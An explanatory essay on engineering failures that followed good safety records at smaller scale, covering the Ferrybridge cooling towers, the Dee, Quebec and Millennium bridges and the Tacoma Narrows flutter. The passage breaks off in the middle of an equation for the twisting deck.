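# Engineering scale-up failures that followed safe records at smaller scale

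## What a safety record shows and what changes with scale

Scale-up means making a design larger, faster, more powerful or more heavily used than earlier versions. It is routine and mostly works. Bridges grow longer, aircraft fly faster, and chemical processes move from the laboratory bench to vessels that hold many tonnes. The usual argument for a scaled-up design is that the earlier versions have done well. In a number of well-studied accidents, the earlier versions really had been safe, but the new one collapsed, exploded or broke up through a mechanism that had been too weak to matter before, or that nobody had needed to think about.

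On 1 November 1965, three of the eight concrete cooling towers at the Ferrybridge C power station in Yorkshire, each 375 feet high, collapsed within an hour in a gale that reached 80 miles per hour. Two weeks later Lord Stonham, a junior minister, admitted in the House of Lords that nobody had tested a tower of this size in a wind tunnel (Hansard, 1965). He then cited "a fairly notable record of experience" at eleven other power stations, where similar towers, approaching the same size, had run for years.

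A written answer to the House of Commons confirmed that no accident comparable to the one at Ferrybridge had happened before (Hansard, 1965). The increase in size also looked modest, and Stonham later described the design as "merely a prolongation upwards of the same type of tower" (Hansard, 1966). The committee of inquiry thought it unlikely that poor materials or workmanship were prime causes. Grace's Guide's *Ferrybridge C Power Station* explains that the problem was the wind. The designers had considered only wind speeds averaged over one minute and had neglected shorter gusts, and the grouping of the towers also played a part. By November 1966 the government thought it might have to strengthen towers at Richborough, Thorpe Marsh and Rugeley A (Hansard, 1966), all of which were on Stonham's list of good experience.

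### What the count contains

A safety record is the number of flights, batches, crossings or uses completed without a disaster under particular conditions. People tend to remember the number and forget the conditions. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that n successes in a row put an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, so 300 operations without a failure are still consistent with a rate of 1 in 100. This limit assumes that the conditions stay the same.

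The count also leaves out the margin, the distance between the load or condition a system meets and the one at which it fails. A tower adds one to the count whether it would have fallen in one more mile per hour of wind or could have stood twice the load. In the Lords debate, the Earl of Bessborough, who had put the question, suggested that tests had covered winds only up to 63 miles per hour. The force of wind on a large object grows with the square of its speed, so a gust of 80 miles per hour pushes about 1.6 times as hard as one of 63, and a gust of 100 pushes 2.5 times as hard. A tower strong enough for the tested wind but not for these larger forces would pass the tests and still fall in a gale.

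Some events do give information about the margin. A precursor is an earlier event with the same mechanism as a disaster that stopped short of one. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, by the nuclear safety consultant William Corcoran (2004), compares a precursor to a recipe with an ingredient missing: add an aggravating factor, or take away something that limited the damage, and it becomes the accident. When a driver runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody, the missing ingredient is another car in the way. On several space shuttle flights before the loss of Challenger, hot gas leaked past the rubber sealing rings in the booster rockets, yet each flight entered the safety record as a success. According to Corcoran, cold enough weather at any of those launches would have destroyed the vehicle.

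As Corcoran admits, precursors are easy to pick out after an accident and much harder to pick out in time. Under a loose enough definition, every accident has had precursors, since something always came before it. Requiring a shared mechanism narrows the field, but an engineer can apply that test only after forming some idea of how the accident would happen. NASA's procedure, described in *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* (Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010), instead looks for anomalies that do not fit the existing risk models, because a mismatch between model and hardware may point to a danger that nobody has understood yet.

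### The range that tests cover

The validated range is the set of conditions in which a design, test or model has been checked against reality. Careful engineers state it along with the result. For example, The Arup Journal (1967) published a formula for the strength of concrete slabs around their supporting columns with a warning not to extrapolate beyond the tests behind it, which covered only symmetrical loads and round, square or nearly square columns.

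The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a study of how far to trust computer simulations, uses a bowling ball to illustrate the problem of predicting beyond tested conditions. Experimenters time the ball's fall from heights of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres and use the times to estimate the strength of gravity. They then check the resulting formula with a drop from 60 metres, the top of their tower, and it predicts the time well. The formula also predicts that a fall from 100 metres would take about four and a half seconds, but the tower is too short to test this. The Council concludes that the confidence anyone should place in that prediction "remains hard to quantify". The formula leaves out air resistance, which matters little for a bowling ball at these speeds but would matter for a basketball.

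A range of this kind has more than one dimension, and people can disagree about where it ends. Suppose the experimenters also drop a baseball and a basketball, and then ask about a softball. On the National Research Council's strict reading, the tests support predictions only for the three balls already dropped, from heights between 10 and 60 metres. On a looser reading, they support predictions for any ball whose size and density fall among those of the three, which includes the softball. But surface roughness also affects drag, and someone who describes balls only by size and density would not notice that the softball's surface puts it outside the tests.

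Ferrybridge fits this pattern. At 375 feet, its new towers were barely outside the validated range for height, since Stonham could point to tests on a design only 7 percent shorter, at 350 feet. But comparing heights did not account for gusts or the grouping of the towers. *Wind Loading on Cooling Towers* (1980) describes a later wind-tunnel method that included both. Its models reproduced the fluctuating wind and the complete site, including neighbouring towers, and the wind speeds it predicted for failure agreed well with evidence from full-size towers. The same work found that the stresses in a cooling tower's shell are sensitive to changes in how the wind load is distributed over it.

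Anything new has to operate in some untested conditions, but these are not all equally dangerous. A step beyond the validated range can be reasonable if the system stays in the same operating regime, which is a set of conditions within which the same mechanism governs how it behaves. The bowling ball at 100 metres is outside the range of the tests but almost certainly in the same regime.

### Three ways to leave the record behind

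The first is size, whose effect has long been known. In Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), excerpted in Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling*, one character says "the larger the machine, the greater its weakness". He is answering another character, who argues that size makes no difference in geometry, so a large machine with its parts in the same ratio as a small one ought to be just as strong. Larger machines are weaker because weight grows in proportion to volume, while strength grows in proportion to cross-section. *Scaling* (Fowler, 2006) gives the example of a chandelier hanging from a rope only just strong enough to hold it. If every length is doubled, the chandelier weighs eight times as much, but the rope has only four times the cross-section and can hold only four times the load, so it breaks.

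This relation is the square-cube law, and it shrinks a structure's safety margin as the structure grows, if the shape and material stay the same. A concrete column 10 metres high and 1 metre square weighs 24 tonnes, at about 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre, so its base carries 24 tonnes per square metre. If every length doubles, the column weighs eight times as much, 192 tonnes, but its base is only four times as large, so the load is 48 tonnes per square metre. Each further doubling doubles the stress again. Ordinary concrete crushes at something like 3,000 tonnes per square metre, so under its own weight alone the column survives six doublings and fails at the seventh, when the stress reaches 3,072 tonnes per square metre. After the sixth doubling the stress is already about half the concrete's strength, but a designer who only counted the columns still standing would have no way to tell.

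The ratio of surface to volume falls with size in the same way. A cube 1 metre on a side has 6 square metres of surface for each cubic metre of volume. At 2 metres it has 3, and at 10 metres it has 0.6. This matters wherever something arises throughout a volume and has to leave through the surface, as heat does in a living body or a chemical vessel. A mouse is about one-twentieth as long as a person, so it has about twenty times as much surface for each unit of volume. It loses heat so fast that, as Fowler notes, it must eat a quarter of its own weight every day to stay warm. A large vessel has the opposite problem, because it retains heat that a small one would lose.

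Greater size sometimes helps and sometimes makes no difference. A larger body keeps a steady temperature more easily. A flea a hundred times longer than normal would weigh a million times as much and have a million times the muscle, so it would still jump three feet. The stress from a given wind also stays the same when every length of a structure doubles, because the force and the cross-section that resists it both grow fourfold. The square-cube law by itself therefore cannot account for Ferrybridge. Whether a larger version is weaker depends on which load would make it fail first, and that can change with size.

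The second way is accumulated use, which changes the object while its design stays the same. Corcoran lists several things that contributed to the damage at Davis-Besse, an American nuclear power plant, including an alloy prone to cracking, then time, temperature and stress, and then small cracks that leaked boric acid onto the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's safety record grew longer each year without an accident, even as corrosion reduced its safety margin. Workers discovered the damage in 2002 while repairing a crack. In a case like this, a long record is itself a reason for worry, because the plant built it up when its equipment was newer.

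The third kind of change is in the surroundings. An object of the same size and in the same condition may be exposed to colder air or a faster flow, or have different objects near it. Challenger's O-rings were exposed to cold, and the Ferrybridge cooling towers to gusts stronger than the averaged wind speeds used in their design. Such changes are easy to miss because nobody has to decide on them and, unlike an increase in a tower's height, they don't appear on a drawing.

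### When a small term becomes the large one

All three routes can take a system from one regime into another, and a formula with two terms is enough to show how. A ball that moves through air meets two kinds of resistance. One comes from the stickiness of the air and grows in proportion to speed. The other comes from pushing air out of the way and grows with the square of speed. UCSD's *9/28 Lecture outline*, from a physics course at the University of California, San Diego, gives the total as

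drag = bv + cv²

where v is the speed, b is proportional to the ball's diameter, and c is proportional to the square of the diameter. For a ball in ordinary air the second term divided by the first comes to about 1,600 times the diameter in metres times the speed in metres per second. For a microscopic oil drop that drifts slowly down, the ratio is about one ten-millionth, and the second term might as well not exist. For a raindrop 1 millimetre across at 0.6 metres per second the two terms are about equal. For a baseball at 5 metres per second the second is some 600 times the first.

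Suppose a tester measures the drag on a bead 1 millimetre across at speeds up to 6 millimetres per second. In every test, the drag doubles when the speed doubles, to within 1 percent. The tester concludes that drag is proportional to speed and uses that rule to predict the drag on a faster bead.

| Speed of the bead | Second term as a share of the first | True drag divided by the predicted drag |
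|---|---|---|
| 6 mm per second (fastest test) | 1% | 1.01 |
| 12 mm per second | 2% | 1.02 |
| 60 mm per second | 10% | 1.1 |
| 0.6 m per second | about 100% | about 2 |
| 6 m per second | about 1,000% | about 11 |

At twice the tested speed the rule is nearly perfect, and at ten times the tested speed it is still good enough for many purposes. Both speeds are outside the validated range but within the same regime, where one mechanism supplies nearly all the force. At a hundred times the tested speed the rule gives half the true drag, and at a thousand times it gives about an eleventh. The second term was already present in the first test but was too small to see. Increasing the ball's size has the same effect on the ratio between the terms as increasing its speed. At 6 millimetres per second, where the bead obeyed the rule closely, a ball 1 metre across has the same ratio as the bead does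 at 6 metres per second.

In this example the error grows smoothly, so anyone who raises the speed in small steps will notice it while it is still small. Other changes of regime happen with less warning. Galileo describes a wooden rod that sticks out of a wall and is as long as it can be without breaking under its own weight. If it is made a hair's breadth longer, it snaps. In both cases, repeating tests under the old conditions is a poor guide to what happens under new ones. A thousand more tests of the bead at 6 millimetres per second would fix the value of b very precisely but give almost no information about c. One careful test at 60 millimetres per second, where the rule is already off by a tenth, would be more useful than all of them.

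## Bridges that outgrew their precedents, 1847 to 2000

In 1977 the British civil engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents, in which they noticed a series of large metal bridges that fell after engineers had built the same type successfully for years. The forensic engineer Sean Brady lists them: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, and two steel box girder bridges, Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne, around 1970. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years.

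Sibly and Walker wrote that the designers in each case had followed the accepted method and provided the strength it called for, and blamed the collapses on "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Some factor that hardly mattered in the small early examples grew with scale until it determined whether the bridge stood. By then, designers had forgotten the basis of the method and the limits within which it held. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, made the study widely known. His *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) lists the conditions that Sibly found before the failures: longer spans, more slender structures, more confidence in calculation, or a smaller factor of safety, generally several at once.

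### The Dee and the Tay

In the 1840s British engineers built most iron railway bridges from cast iron. Foundries seldom cast beams longer than about 30 feet, so for wider gaps engineers joined several beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a reserve. Robert Stephenson's bridge over the River Dee at Chester was the longest of this type, with three spans of 98 feet. Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the government's inspector disliked the design but passed it in 1846, virtually admitting that he did so because so many apparently successful bridges of this type already stood.

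Painters working on the bridge saw its girders sag by several inches, but this warning does not seem to have reached Stephenson. Shortly before the bridge opened to the public, a small crack appeared near a joint between two girders. Stephenson attributed it to a flaw in the casting and had a new section made. Six trains crossed safely on the morning of 24 May 1847, but that afternoon workers added about 18 tons to each span by spreading five inches of ballast over the timbers to protect them from locomotive sparks. They had only just finished when the 6.15 train left Chester. A girder broke under it, the carriages fell into the river, and five people died.

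Sibly and Walker attribute the collapse to a kind of buckling. A load on a beam squeezes its upper part and stretches its lower part. If the beam is long and thin, the squeezed part can bow out sideways, like a ruler pressed at both ends, and the whole beam twists over. A short beam breaks in ordinary bending long before it would buckle, so builders of 30-foot beams could ignore the problem. The ties, which were meant to strengthen the beams, made it worse by compressing them further.

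Captain Simmons of the Royal Engineers, who investigated the Dee Bridge collapse for the Railway Commissioners in 1847, concluded instead that heavy passing loads, repeated often enough, weaken a cast-iron girder. In his view, the bridge fell mainly through use, and its length mattered less. Whether the main cause was length or use, the good record of the shorter bridges was little evidence that this one was safe.

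The Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in a storm in December 1879 with a train and 75 passengers, is a weaker example of a scale-up failure. It was the longest bridge in the world, but none of its spans went beyond what engineers had already built. The court of inquiry blamed weak cross-bracing, and the bridge's engineer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it that night.

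### Quebec

After the Tay disaster, the engineers of the railway bridge over the Firth of Forth chose a massive cantilever design, in which arms reach out from the piers towards each other. The bridge was an immediate success, and engineers around the world copied it. The Quebec Bridge over the St. Lawrence was to have a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the spans of the Forth Bridge. This increase of about 5 percent was smaller than the step in height at Ferrybridge. But the Forth Bridge had been deliberately overbuilt to restore public confidence, so its success was much stronger evidence that a very heavy cantilever could span 1,700 feet than that a lighter one could.

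The Quebec bridge failed at a compression member, a strut that carries load by being squeezed. A short, stout strut fails by crushing, but a long, slender one bows sideways first. Doubling its length without changing its cross-section cuts the load at which it bows to a quarter. The main struts at Quebec consisted of several parallel steel ribs held together by light lattice bars. In smaller bridges the force on such bars was slight, and engineers had little need to calculate it closely. At Quebec the lattice had to keep enormous ribs from bowing separately, and it was too weak.

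The struts also carried more load than the designers had planned for. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had lengthened the span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, but the designers did not revise their estimate of the bridge's own weight to match. By the time anyone noticed the error, much of the steel was already in place, and Cooper accepted the higher stresses. In August 1907 workers found that some of the struts near the pier were bending. An engineer from the site travelled to New York to tell Cooper, who telegraphed the steel company on 29 August to add no more load. The message did not reach the site in time, and the bridge fell that afternoon, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

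Poor management also contributed to the failure. Petroski notes that Cooper never visited the construction site, and that the chief designer, who did, lacked the field experience to interpret what he saw. A royal commission criticised the project's disorganised management and inadequate respect for the size of the structure. With better management, someone might have stopped work when the struts began to bend, but the struts would still have been too weak for the finished bridge.

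### Thirty years apart

Sibly and Walker offered the regular timing only as "a point for discussion". They suggested that 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with what the previous one had learned. In 1993 Petroski took the idea further, speculating that the next major failure would come around 2000 and would most likely involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables running directly to the towers. Early designers had intended this type for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet, and the cables of several new bridges shook unexpectedly in wind and rain.

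No completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed by 2004, when Petroski argued in American Scientist that the failure expected around 2000 had occurred in footbridges instead. The Passerelle Solférino in Paris swayed so much on its opening day in 1999 that the authorities closed it, although 150 people had danced on it to a beat in an earlier test. London's Millennium Bridge closed for the same reason in June 2000, two days after it opened. One was an arch and the other a shallow suspension bridge, but their designers had made the same assumption about how people load a footbridge. Petroski was more tentative in a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, writing that the Millennium Bridge might have been the expected failure, or that the real one might have yet to happen, and that another could follow around 2030.

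The evidence for a cycle is weak because it consists of five dates, and so four gaps, that Sibly and Walker selected in hindsight from 143 accidents. A different selection could give different gaps. For example, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, list a bridge at Angers in France that collapsed under marching soldiers in 1850, killing 226 of them. The cycle omits this collapse, although it came only three years after the Dee collapse and killed far more people. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, published in the same journal volume as Sibly and Walker's paper, assessed 23 major accidents and found that human error of one kind or another was the dominant cause.

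The predicted dates are also loose. After a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that this "might still be in the range" of a failure due in 2000. He later excluded it because the cause was undersized steel plates, not a new type of behaviour. But if a failure seven years from the predicted date counts, the window is 15 years wide, or half of each 30-year cycle. A single failure on a random date would then have an even chance of fitting, and with three candidates in a cycle, the chance that at least one fits would be seven in eight. The original gaps were closer to 30 years than this standard requires, but later extensions of the pattern have used the looser standard.

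Sibly and Walker's account of the mechanism does not depend on the timing of the collapses, and Quebec supports it fairly well. But a list of collapses can't show how often bridges grow safely. Cable-stayed bridges did so at least up to 2004. Their spans more than doubled, and when warnings appeared, engineers fitted dampers, which absorb the energy of vibrations. Petroski worried that this success was making designers overconfident, but it may equally have come from engineers heeding the warnings in time.

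### The Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is a more useful test of the mechanism, because its engineers could go back to the intact structure and measure what had happened. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article in Ingenia by two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge, gives their account. The bridge has three spans, the longest 144 metres, and opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed that day, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at once. When large groups crossed, the deck swung sideways so much that some people had to hold on to the balustrades. The swing died down whenever the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The vertical movement was within the limits the designers had predicted.

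People push the ground sideways as well as down when they walk, because they shift their weight from foot to foot. The sideways push is about a tenth of the vertical one. It changes direction with each step, so at the usual two steps a second it completes one cycle per second. Designers assumed that these pushes would largely cancel in a crowd walking out of step. That assumption is a good one on surfaces that do not move, and researchers had measured the force of walking almost entirely on such surfaces.

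On a moving deck something else happens. Arup's crowd tests showed that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

F = kV

where F is the force, V is the speed of the deck and k is a constant, about 300 newtons for each metre per second. If the deck moves sideways at a tenth of a metre per second, each walker adds a push of about 30 newtons, roughly the weight of three litres of water, in the direction in which the deck is already moving. If the deck is still, the formula gives zero.

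Every bridge also has some natural damping, which resists motion and is likewise proportional to speed. Each walker therefore cancels a fixed amount of it. When there are enough walkers to cancel all of it, any small sway grows. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give the critical number of walkers as

N = 4πcfM / μk

The top of the fraction is the bridge's damping, where c is the damping as a share of the amount that would stop the deck from swinging back and forth, f is the number of sideways swings per second, and M is the mass that takes part in the swing. The bottom is the damping that each walker cancels. The factor μ allows for where people stand, since those near the middle of a span move more than those near its ends. It is about a half for a crowd spread evenly along a simple span. It takes fewer people to set a light bridge with little damping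 in motion.

Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, reported the research that Arup carried out after the closure. Abdulrehem and Ott (2008), in *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge*, describe a test in which engineers added groups of company employees to those already walking on the bridge while an instrument recorded the sway. The sway stayed small at first and then grew abruptly, and the engineers quickly cleared the deck. Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2016), in *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge*, citing Dallard and colleagues, put the critical number of pedestrians at about 165.

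The formula explains this behaviour better than it predicts the exact number of walkers. Abdulrehem and Ott use a mass of 113,000 kilograms, 1.03 swings per second and damping of 0.75 percent, for which the formula gives a threshold of 73 walkers if the crowd is evenly spread. The 2021 simulations by Belykh and colleagues use the same mass and nearly the same frequency but more than two and a half times as much damping, for which it gives about 195. The measured figure lies between the two. Low and Burnton warn that designers are rarely confident of a bridge's natural damping, so an engineer with the right formula in 1999 could still have been wrong about the threshold by a factor of two.

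If the threshold is 165 walkers, the formula implies that 100 walkers cancel about 60 percent of the damping and 150 cancel about 90 percent, yet the deck shows little sign of trouble with either crowd. A log of crossings would list both as safe. A better test would be to push the deck sideways and time how long the sway takes to die away. The sway would last about 11 times as long with 150 walkers on the bridge as with none, and a few such measurements with smaller crowds would show roughly how many walkers it takes to cancel all the damping.

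Low and Burnton report that in the tests the sway sometimes did not start as soon as the crowd exceeded the critical load, as if it needed a trigger, such as a gust of wind. A bridge could therefore carry a dangerous crowd several times without incident. The Ingenia article concludes that a bridge's good performance below the critical load is "not a guide to its future performance" if the crowd reaches that load.

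Other bridges had swayed under crowds before the Millennium Bridge did in 2000. A 1972 report described a German footbridge that swayed strongly with 300 to 400 people on it. In 1975 a crowd of demonstrators set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swinging, and in 1993 researchers described the same thing on a cable-stayed footbridge in Japan. Arup's engineers say that these cases had not been widely published and that practising bridge engineers did not know of them. These earlier cases also undermine Petroski's dating, because they show footbridges and road bridges swaying under crowds throughout the three decades before 2000.

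Scale-up also only partly explains the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge. Dallard and colleagues found that the movement was unrelated to the bridge's technical innovations, and that any bridge that naturally swings sideways fewer than about 1.3 times a second could do the same under a large enough crowd. Auckland's bridge, which also swayed under a crowd, is a large road bridge of conventional design. Low and Burnton point out that even short elevated walkways on slender columns can be at risk. Long, light spans need fewer people to start swaying, but a bridge can also reach its threshold because more people than usual turn up.

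Arup considered stiffening London's Millennium Bridge, but its sideways stiffness would have had to increase at least ninefold. The firm instead added 37 fluid dampers, along with others for vertical movement, and raised the damping of the centre span from under 1 percent to more than 20 percent. The bridge reopened in February 2002.

### Whether walkers must fall into step

Arup's engineers first attributed the sway to people walking in step. In their account, a few people happen to step together and move the deck slightly. Others find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, and their combined pushes make it larger. Abdulrehem and Ott analysed a model of this kind, in which each walker has a natural pace and the deck's motion shifts the timing of the steps. In this model, the crowd must reach a threshold size before the bridge sways only because people's natural paces differ.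 If everyone had the same pace, a crowd of any size would start the bridge swaying.

Belykh, Jeter and Belykh treated this as a defect. Their own model also accounts for how hard people push, and it has a threshold even for identical walkers. In its simulations, the sway became large only if people locked into step, but it began while their steps were still slipping in and out of time with the deck.

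The 2021 paper argues that falling into step is a consequence of the sway, not its cause. If two people on a still deck put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing left and the other right with equal force, the pushes cancel. If the deck slides left during the step, it carries both feet with it. The leg pushing left then leans further out and pushes harder, while the other stands more upright and pushes less. The result is a net push in the direction of the movement, although neither person has changed pace. In one of the paper's three simulations the walkers cannot synchronise, and the bridge still becomes unstable at the predicted number of people.

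The observations mostly favour this account. Few of the bridges reviewed showed any evidence of synchrony, and the most definitive study estimated that only about 20 percent of the crowd walked in time with the deck. The centre span of the Millennium Bridge swung about once every two seconds, so people would have had to take one step a second, half the normal rate, to match it. Low and Burnton write that in tests at that frequency, people followed a snaking path, as passengers do on a ship at sea, and did not need to slow down.

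The simulations depend on how people keep their balance, which experiments have not settled. A simulated walker who places each foot according to their speed relative to the ground adds energy to the bridge's motion, while one who goes by speed relative to the deck removes it. The paper cites laboratory tests that lean towards the first. Its conclusion matters to designers because, if synchrony were the cause, they could make a bridge safe by ensuring that it did not swing at walking pace. The paper calls that strategy potentially dangerous. At the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded a balloon festival crowd causing two sideways motions at once, neither at the average walking rate. The trust that runs the bridge now closes it at the festival's peak times.

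## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

On 7 November 1940, a suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows, a strait in Washington State, twisted apart in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, four months after it opened. It is the fourth collapse on Sibly and Walker's list, and the new type of behaviour is easiest to see in this one because an engineering professor filmed it. The designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour (Cheruku, 2018, *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie*). Wind force increases with the square of wind speed, so the wind that destroyed the bridge pushed on it only about an eighth as hard as the wind they had allowed for.

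### Deflection theory

A heavy truck on a suspension bridge pulls the cables out of their natural curve, so the deck dips under the truck and rises elsewhere. Nineteenth-century engineers limited this movement with stiffening trusses, deep steel frames that run along the sides of the deck and spread the load. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan's deflection theory showed that large bridges need less stiffening than engineers had thought, because the cables also resist the truck. The weight of the bridge keeps them taut and pulls them back towards their curve, much as wet blankets on a washing line keep it from dipping when a bird lands on it.

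The tension in the cables at the middle of the span is

H = wL / 8r

where w is the weight of the bridge per foot, L is the span, and r is the sag of the cables as a fraction of the span. A heavier or longer bridge has more tension and so needs less help from a truss. On this theory, greater size made a bridge safer.

Leon Moisseiff, an engineer who worked for New York City, translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge. STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) describes the shallower stiffening that followed. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903, the last major bridge designed by the older method, had trusses 40 feet deep, compared with 25 feet on the Manhattan Bridge, completed in 1909. On the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, Othmar Ammann left out the stiffening truss almost entirely and relied on weight. By 1939, Ammann and Moisseiff's Bronx-Whitestone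 Bridge had solid steel girders only 11 feet deep.

These bridges carried their traffic well, which was good evidence that the theory worked for traffic loads. Each success made the next reduction in deck depth look like a small step, and shallower decks were cheaper. But deep trusses also stiffened decks against twisting and let wind through their open frames, and nobody was calculating these effects. While decks were still heavy or wide enough, losing this protection made no visible difference, so the safety record of the thinner bridges did not show how little protection was left.

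### The 1938 review

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state, first designed the Tacoma bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Federal officials wanted something cheaper, and the state hired Moisseiff. He lengthened the main span from 2,600 to 2,800 feet, which made it the third longest in the world, and replaced the trusses with plate girders 8 feet deep. With the cables 39 feet apart, the span was 72 times the width of the bridge and 350 times the depth of its girders. Cheruku puts the same ratios at 47 and 168 for the Golden Gate Bridge, whose centre span was also about 3.5 times as heavy per foot.

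Under deflection theory, a light bridge should have been too flexible. Moisseiff compensated by hanging the cables flatter, with a sag of about one-twelfth of the span instead of the one-seventh to one-tenth used on other bridges. By the formula above, this raises the tension by 20 to 70 percent for the same weight and span. Flat cables can make a light bridge as stiff under a truck as a heavy one, but they do not add mass, and a light deck takes less energy to set in motion.

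In August 1938 three engineers reviewed the design for the state. They wrote that they had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and stiffening trusses, but that they had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They acknowledged that the span-to-width ratio of 72 was unprecedented, but it did not concern them. They thought a deck was too narrow only if the wind could push it sideways far enough to make drivers uncomfortable. Taut cables resist that push, as width does, and the bridge's own weight accounted for about six-sevenths of the stress in the Tacoma cables. The engineers defended the shallow girders in the same way, citing the George Washington Bridge, and believed the span could safely have been even longer.

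This reasoning treats the wind as a steady sideways push. The inquiry into the collapse later confirmed that the bridge was strong enough to withstand such a push. The reviewers did not consider whether wind could make the deck move up and down or twist. Another engineer, T. L. Condron, said he was not qualified to check the design of a long suspension bridge. He thought the design was probably sound but recommended that the state consider widening the bridge before work began. The state kept Moisseiff's design. According to STRUCTURE magazine, the reviewers seem to have given Moisseiff the benefit of the doubt because of his standing, although he had never before been chief structural engineer of a suspension bridge.

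### The warnings

Wind had wrecked suspension bridges before. *Structural instability of nonlinear plates modelling suspension bridges* (2015) describes the same kind of twisting as at Tacoma in the Brighton Chain Pier in England, which fell in 1836. A bridge at Wheeling, on the Ohio River, fell in 1854, and the Niagara-Clifton Bridge fell in 1889. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed this history and wrote that the problem was not new and the old difficulties "had simply been forgotten". The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* explains that leading designers of the 1930s blamed the early collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship.

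Designers also had a better reason to discount these cases. The early bridges were much shorter and lighter, and weight does protect a deck from wind. But Moisseiff's bridge was so slender and light for its length that it had largely lost this protection. It was exposed to wind much as the early bridges had been, despite being much larger.

There were warnings from the newest bridges too. The Thousand Islands Bridge in New York State, which opened in 1938, and the Bronx-Whitestone and Deer Isle bridges, which opened in 1939, moved in the wind. The Tacoma engineers heard rumours about the Bronx-Whitestone in the summer of 1939, while their own bridge was being built. When they later asked Moisseiff, he admitted that it and the Deer Isle Bridge moved like theirs, though much less.

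The Tacoma deck was already bouncing in May 1940, and some workmen chewed lemons to prevent seasickness. The state hired Bert Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study the problem. Cheruku reports waves of 48 inches in winds of 3 to 4 miles per hour, while at other times the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35. That autumn the deck stayed steady in storms of more than 50 miles per hour. Eldridge told a newspaper that the bounce was harmless because the centre span could rise and fall 10 feet or more with changes in temperature.

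He was probably right about the bounce, because the inquiry found no evidence that it had damaged the structure. But the harmless bouncing was misleading, because a twisting motion destroyed the bridge. Twisting has a different mechanism, so months of bouncing gave almost no information about it.

Farquharson's two wind-tunnel models, a 54-foot model of the whole bridge and a model of a short section of the deck, gave some warning. According to WSDOT's *"Galloping Gertie" collapses November 7, 1940*, the model twisted under certain conditions. Farquharson later told reporters that he and his colleagues had said at the time that the same motion on the real bridge "would be the end of the bridge". He finished his study on 2 November and blamed the solid girders. He proposed cutting holes in them or covering them with curved steel to deflect the wind. The state chose the curved steel and was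 drafting the contract on the day the bridge fell. The curved steel might not have helped, because the inquiry found some evidence that streamlining would have made the twisting worse.

### Torsional flutter

On the morning of 7 November the deck was moving in eight or nine waves, about 38 times a minute, and Eldridge thought the motion was smaller than on other days. Just after ten o'clock it changed to a twist, with the two halves of the span tilting in opposite directions. Each swing over and back took about five seconds, and the roadway reached angles of 45 degrees. An hour later a 600-foot section fell, and the rest of the centre span soon followed. Everyone on the bridge escaped, but a dog in an abandoned car died.

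The bridge's twisting was torsional flutter, in which a structure's own motion causes it to draw energy from a steady wind. Cheruku and others compare it to an oscillator with negative damping, which adds energy to each swing instead of removing it as ordinary damping does.

In *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, Green and Unruh explain the bridge engineer Allan Larsen's mechanism for how the wind could keep the deck twisting at Tacoma. As the edge of the deck facing the wind rises through the level position, the wind strikes the underside, and a vortex, a whirl of low-pressure air, forms on the sheltered top surface near that edge. It pulls the edge further up, in the direction it is already moving. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind's speed. On the day of the collapse, it would have reached the middle at about the time the deck stopped tilting and began to turn back.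 It then passed over the far half of the deck, which was now rising, and again pulled in the direction of the motion. When the deck passed through level, a new vortex formed on the underside and the process repeated in reverse.

The speed of the wind decides whether the pull comes at the right time. If the vortex takes exactly one full cycle of the twist to cross the deck, it adds as much energy as it removes. At slightly lower wind speeds it takes longer and slows the twisting. At higher speeds it crosses sooner and feeds the motion. Since the vortex drifts at a quarter of the wind speed, the critical speed is

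U = 4fB

where f is the number of twists per second and B is the width of the deck. With a width of 12 metres and 0.19 twists per second, this gives about 9 metres per second, or 20 miles per hour. The wind that morning was about twice as fast. Larsen's simple version predicts the critical speed well, but Green and Unruh point out that it does not reproduce how the wind's effect grows at higher speeds.

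The equation for the twisting deck shows what happens on either side of the critical speed. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use a form equivalent to

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

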